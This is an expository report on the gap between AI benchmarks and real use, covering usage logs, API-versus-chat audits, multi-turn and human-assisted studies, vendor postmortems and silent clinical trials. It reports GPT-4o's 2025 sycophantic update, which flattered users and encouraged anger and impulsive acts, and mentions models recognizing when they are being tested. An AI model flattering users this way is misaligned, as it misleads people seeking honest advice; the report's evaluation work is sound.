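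LMSYS-Chat-1M has a similar problem for a different reason. Visitors to the website where it was collected came to test models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. The inputs also depended heavily on the model. Zheng and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged user messages in 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 23% of those with Vicuna-33B, on the same website. Visitors could choose their model, so people looking for one with few restrictions may have settled on Vicuna-33B. A developer who used GPT-3.5-Turbo's traffic to predict Vicuna-33B's would have underestimated the share of flagged conversations by a factor of ten.

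The public logs are also old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws its 100,000 conversations from WildChat, in which people were mostly talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It also excludes non-English conversations and inputs too ambiguous to categorize. Prepared tests tend to lack ambiguous inputs too, so filtering them out makes the log more like a test set.

A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end, and uses only data from before September 2024 to avoid activity that doesn't look like conversation. For most purposes, the usable data in the best-known public log is therefore more than two years old.

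Neither public log covers an agent that works for hours in a company's files, or a support assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. The companies' own studies are more recent and cover more people, but outsiders can't read the conversations behind them. To protect privacy, Anthropic also leaves out topics that fall below a minimum number of users or conversations. This hides rare requests, the ones a test builder is most likely to have overlooked.

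In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations without reading them. The researchers wrote questions, such as what type of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for each conversation. Because nobody could check these answers against the private conversations, the groups first tried their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual and less creative than WildChat. The researchers discovered this distribution shift only because they had a rare chance to use the same questions on both datasets.

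### Comparing benchmarks with use

*From Images to Tasks* (2026), a study of how people use models that accept images, measures the mismatch between benchmarks and real use. It collects 253 benchmark papers containing 1,173 separate tasks and uses two language models to label the abilities each task requires. For each combination of abilities, it then computes a supply-to-demand ratio, which is the combination's share of benchmark tasks divided by its share of real sessions. A ratio of 1 means the shares match.

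The ratio can be computed for any test set and usage log, and it is the reciprocal of the importance weight. In Kucia and Gawlik's comparison, it was 0.3 for class schedules and 4.4 for internships.

*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) uses surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses of language models: summarizing, getting technical help, having work reviewed, structuring data, generating text and finding information. It identifies well-aligned existing benchmarks for only four of them, and argues that benchmarks concentrate on code generation and factual recall. Programming was 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, so the emphasis on code fits that service badly, although it would fit a programming assistant well.

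Even benchmarks for programmers can miss common work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) builds 1,530 tasks from recordings of people using a terminal, the text window where developers type commands, and compares them with the 241 distinct tasks in Terminal-Bench, a popular benchmark that experts wrote by hand. Terminal-Bench has very few tasks that involve managing cloud servers, running groups of software containers or setting up automatic build-and-release pipelines, though these are routine for developers. *TerminalWorld* may have gaps too, since people choose which sessions to record.

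### Do benchmark scores still predict what people prefer?

A benchmark can rank systems correctly even if it doesn't resemble real use. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this by comparing 160 benchmark scores with human ratings of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. The researchers chose topics that resembled common uses. At least three paid annotators rated each answer against one from GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

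Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings in every broad area of use, which is the study's best evidence for using cheap tests. Among narrower categories, however, ratings for safety, adversarial dishonesty and adversarial harmfulness correlated negatively with most benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety and honesty rules more easily, or that the safety benchmarks aren't very good.

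Ratings for open question answering and language assistance, such as making a complaint about a parking space sound friendlier, were unrelated to most benchmarks. Language assistance is an important exception because it resembles a large part of real traffic. About two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to change text that the user supplies. If writing is 24% of messages, these requests are about 16% of all messages.

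The study's main weakness is that it covers only four models, all versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Almost any skill that improves with size will correlate with any other skill that does. Four models can also end up in the same order on a benchmark and a human rating by chance. There are 24 possible orders, so if the orders were random, about 370 of the 8,800 benchmark-rating pairs would match perfectly.

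Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for the whole pattern of correlations. Three is the most possible with four models, because subtracting each test's average leaves only three independent numbers. They predicted each model's human ratings from the other three fairly accurately, but they caution against reading much into this because the sample is small.

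So the study supports using benchmarks to tell a small Llama 2 model from a large one. It gives much weaker support for using them to choose between two candidates of similar ability from different developers, which is the choice the shop is likely to face. Even with a perfect correlation, the shop could only rank the candidates correctly, and it still wouldn't know what share of its customers would get a bad answer.

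### What a failure report can establish

A postmortem is a written account of a fault and its causes. One postmortem can establish that a certain kind of fault can get past a certain set of tests, but not how often this happens. Developers seldom publish reports of faults that their tests caught before release, and nobody can report faults that went unnoticed, so the total needed to calculate a rate is unknown. Developers also write postmortems about their own systems and choose which ones to publish.

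### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests run before the release. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Separate safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version.

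Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behavior felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the model because its scores were good, despite a few experts' unease.

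Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause GPT-4o's sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, so this probably pushed the model towards flattery. In its first statement, reproduced on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI also uses these ratings in its A/B tests, so a model trained to earn good ratings would tend to do well in those tests.

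Distribution shift explains only part of this case. The A/B test ran on live traffic, so its inputs were realistic, but it still missed the fault. A live shadow run would have missed it too, unless someone had graded the hidden answers for flattery. The main problem was that OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery. But use had also changed. OpenAI wrote that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, and flattery is more dangerous in such advice than in an answer about code.

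OpenAI later added sycophancy to its release tests and decided that problems with a model's behavior could block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August and early September 2025, a growing number of people complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run Claude, while the model had not changed.

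The first began on 5 August. Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, and users got worse answers from them. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during the incident.

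On 25 August a faulty setting on some servers began inserting odd characters into answers, such as Thai words in a reply to an English question. Around the same time, a change to the code that picks each next word exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The fault sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. This happened only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

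A fault that affects few requests can still affect many users. If 0.8% of requests fail at random, a user who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. Anthropic's case was more complicated because the rate rose and a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. As a result, some users got consistently bad responses while others saw nothing wrong.

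An average score can miss such a fault. Suppose one in five misrouted requests received a bad answer when it would otherwise have received a good one. The overall pass rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points if 0.8% of traffic was misrouted, and by 3.2 points if 16% was. The standard error of the shop's 500-question test was 1.2 points, so the test could not detect the smaller drop, and could detect the larger one only if it ran on live servers during the worst hours.

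Anthropic had used evaluations, canary releases and spot checks. It says the evaluations were noisy and that they didn't capture the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The complaints described different symptoms on different platforms, so they didn't point to one cause. Anthropic then developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions, and planned to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

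Anthropic's figures are unusually precise for a postmortem, but they only cover the share of requests that went to the wrong servers. They don't show what share of answers were worse as a result.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes, each of which got through testing for a different reason.

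On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code does by default because long delays were making the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests therefore detected the loss in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they would rather wait.

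The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money by having Claude Code delete its older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug.

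A test that starts a fresh session and finishes within the hour can't trigger this bug. Anthropic's staff could have run into it in their daily work, but two unrelated experiments made it harder to notice. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions. The engineers took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic has since decided to have more of its staff use the exact version the public gets.

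The third change was an instruction, added on 16 April, for Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations Anthropic chose. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a wider range of tests than before. On one of those tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each did 3% worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions.

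## Experiments that change how the same question reaches the model

Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code affected the software around the model but not the model itself. Usage logs can't isolate the effects of such changes because the questions, users and software all vary at once. An experiment can keep the question fixed and change one thing, such as its wording or its route to the model.

### The API and the chat page

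Most benchmark scores come from an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to a model, but most of the public uses a chat page. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores carry over by sending identical prompts through both routes to two versions of ChatGPT, two of Gemini and three of Claude. They ran every prompt five times and collected the answers between March and May 2026.

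Six of their nine benchmarks cover general skills, such as school mathematics and common sense, and the other three cover social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy. The sycophancy test uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It pairs each post with a version in which the writer is in the wrong, and a model fails the pair if it sides with the writer both times.

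The researchers used new accounts and fresh browser profiles, and turned off memory, other personalization, web search and other tools. Gemini had no switch for search, so they instructed it not to search on both routes. To keep model updates from affecting the comparison, they submitted each prompt by both routes within seconds of each other. They then removed the page formatting and graded all answers the same way.

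Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the chat page, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse on the chat page, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The gaps on individual benchmarks varied much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the sycophancy pairs through the API and 44.2% on the chat page, while GPT 5.3 Instant scored 2.5 to 3 points higher on the chat page on three benchmarks. Sycophancy had by far the largest average gap, at 11.9 points, compared with an average of about 2.4 for the other eight benchmarks.

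Answers on the chat page were also less consistent. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, averaged 94.8% on the chat page and 96.9% through the API.

The two routes often ranked the systems differently. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.96 on the specialist knowledge test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions where all the systems scored about 92% to 96%.

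Wang and colleagues compare the loss on the chat page to downgrading a full model version, because GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differ by 4.5 points through the API. That figure ignores the direction of the differences. The newer model scored 1.3 points lower on average, so the 4.5-point figure is a poor measure of a downgrade.

### Trying to reproduce the chat page

One possible cause is the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company places before each conversation. The researchers added publicly circulated copies of these instructions to their API requests for five of the systems. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat page's level, so the instructions may explain much of the difference in consistency.

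The copied instructions did not explain the difference in accuracy. The paper reports an average absolute gap of 6.5 points without the instructions and 6.4 with them. The averages from its table of individual results are smaller, about 3.8 and 4.2, but they don't show an improvement either. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% through the API and 91.3% on the chat page, but only 63.0% through the API with the copied instructions. The copies may be incomplete or out of date, so the real instructions could still be part of the cause.

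The researchers also varied the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each word. They tested four models on two benchmarks, and no sampling setting changed accuracy significantly. Changing how much the model reasoned had a significant effect in one of the eight model-benchmark pairs, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points. They ran each setting only three times, so they could have missed small effects.

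The API and the chat page may also use different models. Companies generally don't disclose which exact version answers on the chat page, so the researchers matched systems by name and documentation. On WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the chat page. A different model version or a different amount of reasoning could produce a gap like that, but outsiders can't check whether either did.

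The paper's main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes one continuous session for the 200 social-bias questions. In a follow-up with a new chat for each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1%, close to the original 84.0% and still well below the 88.8% it scored through the API. The shared session therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap with the API.

### Logged-in users

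Most people leave a chatbot's memory on, so their earlier conversations can influence its answers. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into their own account and returned the answers. The researchers compared these with answers they got from the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through stateless API requests, which give the model no record of earlier conversations.

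On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, the answers users received varied more than the API's. When the prompt asked for companies, 93% of the API's answers included Tesla, compared with 35% of the answers users received.

Recommendations have no correct answer, so this variety may be harmless or even useful. Only four prompts came from benchmarks, and the researchers chose ones on which the models already gave inconsistent answers. These prompts show that two users can get different answers to the same benchmark question, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to estimate the effect on average accuracy. Some of the variation may come from the chat page, since the API audit found differences with memory turned off.

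For a larger test, Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated ten users, each asking 514 MMLU questions, and placed either an old WildChat conversation or a short personal profile before each question. All of Gemini's scores with these additions were lower than its lowest score without them. The spread between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. But a stranger's old conversation is a crude substitute for a product's memory, and scores for real users might vary more or less.

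### Different wording with the same facts

People also phrase the same request differently. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite benchmark prompts in the style of 1,200 invented people. They started with 100 short descriptions, such as a person's job or hobby, and made 12 versions of each by adding an age group, an education level, a native language or a gender or sexual identity. A language model then discarded any rewrite that no longer contained the information needed for the answer. The researchers also had the prompts rewritten in standard American English to separate the effect of style from the effect of rewriting.

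The paper tested ten open models on reading comprehension, common sense and programming. It reports gaps of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points, respectively, between the best and worst quarters of the personas, but these appear to be relative changes. For example, Qwen-3-32b's programming accuracy fell by a third, from 18% to 12%, but that is only 6 percentage points. Its common-sense accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

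The worst-scoring prompts tended to have simpler sentences and more expressions of doubt. Fourteen personas did consistently badly on all three tests, and nine of them had less than a high-school education. Truong and colleagues warn that a model's imitation of these people may not match how they write. The experiment therefore shows that style affects scores, but it doesn't show how well the models serve any real group.

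More natural wording doesn't always lower the score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The original test required a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and banned clarifying questions. Exam-style prompts may also help a model recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the same 60 cases in four formats. A doctor checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the medical facts and the urgency.

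| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam instructions | A letter | 81.8% |
| Original, without exam instructions | Free text | 80.6% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% |
| Patient-style | A letter | 84.4% |

With patient-style wording, requiring a letter raised the score by 5.7 points. Some of that difference may come from grading, because two LLM judges converted each free-text answer into one of the four letters. In the four cases that were unambiguous emergencies, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and 50% in free text with patient-style wording. In all of those free-text failures, the model recommended same-day care, but the judges graded the answer as C, which means care within 24 to 48 hours. The design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how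 the judges scored it.

In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, free text helped GPT-5.2. It correctly recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Both Claude models were right every time in either format. A team can't apply a standard correction for exam-style questions, because even the direction of the effect depends on the case and the model.

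### Giving the details one at a time

These rewrites kept all the necessary facts in one message, but many WildChat users left some out at first. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when the facts arrive gradually. They split 600 complete instructions into smaller pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give how many snowballs Jay needs, how fast Jay makes them and how fast they melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

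The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. As a control, they gave each model all the details at once in a bulleted list. Scores on the list averaged 95% of those on the original instructions, so rewording alone had little effect. When the models received the details gradually, scores averaged 39% lower than on the original instructions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on database queries was 93.0% with the original instruction, 86.5% with the list and 46.0% with the details given gradually.

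The models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it even after new information contradicted it. The main problem was inconsistency, as the gap between a model's best and worst runs more than doubled, while scores in its best runs fell by 16%. In a test on four of the six tasks, restating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it achieved with the complete instruction.

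The simulated user was easier than a real one in some ways, since it eventually supplied every detail and seldom went off topic. But it held back information more strictly than most people would. Laban and Hayashi addressed this objection with a smaller experiment on two models, in which splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the size of the loss may differ for current ones.

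### Putting a person in between

A real user decides what to ask, when to stop and whether to believe the answer. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), participants answered MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. They could write whatever they liked to the chatbot, and they received $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. The main study recruited 650 people. The dataset, which includes two pilots, contains 7,336 conversations about 396 questions.

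Chang and colleagues also asked each model every question 50 times without a person involved. When the model had to reply with only a letter, its accuracy in a subject differed from the accuracy of people using it by 21 points on average. When it could write freely, the average difference was 10 points, so about half of the apparent gap came from the answer format.

People using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. People using Llama did worse than the model alone on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. Without people, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama, but its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they tried the question themselves first. A company that chose between the models by benchmark alone would overestimate the benefit of the stronger one.

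A model's accuracy when answering a question alone was also a weak predictor of people's accuracy when answering it with the model's help, with a correlation of about 0.45. If the two accuracies had followed the same distribution, sampling noise would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark, meaning that the person copied the question almost word for word and then submitted the model's answer. The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of them, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69%, the person's first message was not a close copy of the question, and people often left out information the model needed. These shares are approximate because a separate copy of GPT-4o sorted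 the conversations.

The chatbots still helped people. Among those who first tried a question alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after they used the chatbot, while 10% of right answers became wrong.

### Training a simulated user

Because human studies are expensive, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to simulate a participant. The simulator receives the exam question and writes an opening message. After each reply, it either writes another message or submits an answer. They trained it on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159, simulating ten conversations per question.

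Training the simulator raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. Before training, the simulator made too few of the mistakes people make, so it overestimated how well they would do.

For Llama, the simulator was not much better than asking the question directly and letting the model write freely, which already gave a correlation of 0.61. The improvement was clearer for GPT-4o, where the direct method gave 0.49. Even the trained simulator accounts for only about 40% of the variation in accuracy between questions. The participants were also paid to answer other people's exam questions, so a team that wanted to use simulated customers in shadow evaluation would need to check them against its own conversations.

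### When people don't take the advice

People can also receive good advice and ignore it. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed studies of decisions about whether and where to seek medical care. Language models alone were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and laypeople alone in 47.3% to 62.4%, so one might expect combining the two to help.

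*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomized trial with 600 laypeople in Germany. Each participant read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. The participant then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again.

ChatGPT's advice made almost no difference: 54.8% of choices were correct before it and 54.2% after. Ada's advice raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada alone was right in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, so people using it did a little worse than the app. When a participant's first choice was wrong and Ada's advice was right, the participant switched to the right choice only 37% of the time. Of the people who saw ChatGPT's advice, 83% kept their original choice.

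Participants saw prepared results and did not type questions into either system themselves, so the trial measures how people respond to advice. It does not capture the effect of missing details and unclear questions, which caused many of the errors in ChatBench. The trial took place in March 2024, and advice from newer models might have a different effect.

### Comparing the sizes of the effects

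The table orders the changes roughly by size. It leaves out personalization because the study of real users included too few benchmark questions to estimate an effect on accuracy.

| Change | Measured difference | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Details spread over several messages | 39% of the original score lost | Laban and Hayashi |
| A person uses the model to answer | 10 points on average, in either direction | Chang and colleagues |
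| A person decides after seeing Ada's advice | About 6 points below Ada alone | Kopka and colleagues |
| Free text instead of a letter, with patient-style wording | 5.7 points lower | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Chat page instead of the API | 3.4 points lower | Wang and colleagues |
| Writing style | 2 to 6 points between the best and worst quarters of styles, for one model | Truong and colleagues |

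Missing details are the best candidate for the largest cause, because they produced the biggest loss in a controlled experiment and appeared in many of the failed ChatBench conversations. The order of the smaller effects is much less certain, because the studies used different questions and measured different things. For example, the 10-point figure from ChatBench averages the size of the differences regardless of direction, while the 3.4-point figure from the API audit allows gains and losses to cancel out.

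The effects can't be added together either. A ChatBench conversation may include new wording, missing details and several messages, so its 10 points already contain some of the other effects. The ranking may also partly reflect improvements in the models, because the two largest effects come from models released in early 2025 or before, while the API audit and the four-format medical comparison used models from 2025 and 2026.

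## Running a new system silently on live inputs

In a live shadow run, the candidate receives the requests that customers are sending now, so the shop doesn't have to simulate how customers word their requests, which details they leave out, or the software around the model.

### From a copied request to a graded pair

Suppose the shop wants to put a new language model into its support assistant. As in Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, the shop's software sends a copy of each request to the new model while the current assistant answers the customer. In the setup on tianpan.co (2026), the new model starts only after the real reply has been sent, so nobody waits for two models. Existing software can do the copying, such as LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to language models. Its *A/B Testing* documentation describes a setting that names a "silent" model and collects its responses in the background,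 which is a shadow test rather than an A/B test.

The candidate also needs the conversation so far and the same help pages and account data as the current assistant. If the candidate looks up an order an hour after the current assistant did, the parcel may have shipped in between, and graders will blame the candidate for a change in the database. The evaluation can avoid this by saving the current assistant's tool results and returning them when the candidate makes the same lookups.

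Tools that change something need more care, because a candidate that can pay refunds will pay each one a second time. HelpMeTest's *Shadow Testing* suggests giving the shadow version its own database, or copying only requests that read data. The second option doesn't suit a chat assistant, because a single message can lead to both a lookup and a payment. The shop has to apply the restriction to individual tools instead. It can let the candidate look up orders but intercept the refund call, record the amount, and return a simulated confirmation. Simulating tools gets harder when later steps depend on earlier results, a problem that *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats separately.

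For each request, the shop stores the input, both outputs, the time and cost of each, and enough detail to sort the results into slices later. A grader then sees the two answers without knowing which system wrote which. The answers appear in random order to offset the order bias of LLM judges.

Suppose graders mark 1,000 pairs. Both answers pass in 800 pairs and both fail in 80. Only the candidate passes in 70, and only the current assistant passes in 50. The candidate's pass rate is therefore 87%, and the current assistant's is 85%. The difference depends only on the 120 disagreements, and its standard error is √(120 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 1.1 points. If the shop had given each version 1,000 different customers, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points, and the shop would have needed twice as many conversations to match the shadow run's precision.

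A two-point lead with a standard error of 1.1 could be luck. The 50 cases in which only the candidate fails may be more useful than the average, because staff can read them all in an afternoon and may find that most involve, say, gift cards. Staff should also read some of the pairs in which the judge passed both answers, in case it missed the same fault in both.

### What mirroring costs

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a price of about two cents per document for an agent that reads hospital notes. The table assumes that the candidate also costs two cents per request, the shop receives 10,000 requests a day, and an LLM judge costs one cent per pair.

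| Over 30 days | Mirroring all traffic | Mirroring 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests copied | 300,000 | 15,000 |
| Running the candidate | $6,000 | $300 |
| Judging every pair | $3,000 | $150 |
| Expected cases of a fault that affects 1 request in 10,000 | 30 | 1.5 |

The 15,000 pairs are more than enough to estimate an average pass rate. The 5% run is much less reliable for finding rare faults, with a 22% chance of never encountering the 1-in-10,000 fault. It is also a poor test of whether the candidate can handle the busiest hour of the day. Whatever share the shop chooses, it should sample whole conversations, because a random 5% of messages would capture only isolated pieces of many conversations.

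Human labor can cost far more than the computing. Gallifant and colleagues ran their agent silently on 884 notes, which at their price comes to less than $19. In another part of the study, staff working without the agent took a median of about seven minutes per note. At that pace, reviewing 884 notes would take more than 100 hours.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have produced the best-documented evidence on shadow runs. In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about current patients while the clinicians treating them can't see the predictions. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list "shadow evaluation" among the names for this practice.

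Medicine suits the method because routine care often reveals the correct answer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts at admission how long each child will stay. Researchers ran the model for six months in 2024, on 1,052 admissions, and compared its predictions with the actual lengths of stay. With a support assistant, no later event like a discharge shows whether an answer was right, so somebody has to judge the answers.

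Hiding the predictions also keeps them from changing the outcomes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites research on models that worked but seemed to get worse after release, because staff acted on the warnings and changed the outcomes that the models had predicted.

Few silent trials have been published. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of medical AI after its development. From 1,214 records they kept 18 studies, and they describe only two in which researchers ran a model in real time and withheld its output from clinicians. The real number is higher, because they included only peer-reviewed work in English and the study by Gallifant and colleagues appeared after their search.

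A separate review that covers only silent trials found huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials reported technical scores of no clinical use, and others did not describe how the model performed in the clinic. There are no formal guidelines for these trials. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring something closely related to the outcome that matters for patients.

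### A kidney model that flagged everyone

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one failure and its repair in unusual detail. The team, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, built a model to predict from an ultrasound whether a child with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine, would need surgery. The condition resolves by itself in some infants, and working out which ones need surgery can take years of ultrasound scans and sometimes painful tests.

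They had 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 patients and held back a random fifth as a test. On these the model's AUROC was 0.90, meaning that if it compared a kidney that needed surgery with one that didn't, it would score the first higher 90% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.50.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for 523 new examinations while the clinicians worked as usual. The AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, including all the healthy ones.

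The team first suspected that the patients had changed. The new ones were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and 42% of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, up from 36%. Both differences were statistically significant. But when the team gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney, the AUROC rose only to 0.51. Blanking out either input alone raised it to 0.57 at most.

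The cause was the file format of the images. The original scans were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Cropping and adjusting both sets in the same way made no difference. When the team also saved the new images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.85 without any training on the new patients. It was 0.84 with the images alone, so age and side hardly mattered.

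The team had found this fix using the first trial's data, so they needed new patients to confirm it. They retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial on 711 examinations, where the AUROC was 0.91.

The original test couldn't have revealed the fault, since its images came from the same files as the training images. Drift alarms would have flagged age, which had shifted, but reweighting the test by age would have corrected for the wrong variable. The silent trial exposed the failure before it could affect a patient, but the team still needed a series of experiments to find the cause.

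The repaired model also performed less well than 0.91 suggests. At the chosen threshold, it caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys in the second trial but cleared only 54% of the others, so about four in five of the kidneys it flagged belonged to children who didn't have surgery. The team counted repeated scans of the same child as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. Surgery is also an imperfect measure of obstruction, because the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon and the family.

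In a more recent case, Gallifant and colleagues tested a language-model agent that reads doctors' notes about cancer patients and looks for six harmful side effects of immunotherapy. It also records how severe each one is, whether the doctor attributes it to the drug, and how certain the doctor is. They scored the agent by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. On 263 older notes, F1 for current side effects was 0.92 or 0.93 for detection, attribution and certainty. In a three-month silent run in 2025, the combined F1 for the three was 0.72.

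The two figures may not use exactly the same averaging, but a 20-point drop is too large to dismiss for that reason. Gallifant and colleagues attribute it to changes in how doctors write notes and in the mix of patients. Unlike the Toronto team, they didn't test each explanation separately, so the cause is less certain.

### The conversation after the first different reply

In a support conversation, the customer's next message depends on the last reply, whereas each medical prediction above stands alone. tianpan.co's main objection to shadow runs is that the customer has reacted only to the current system, so the log can't contain the conversation the candidate would have had.

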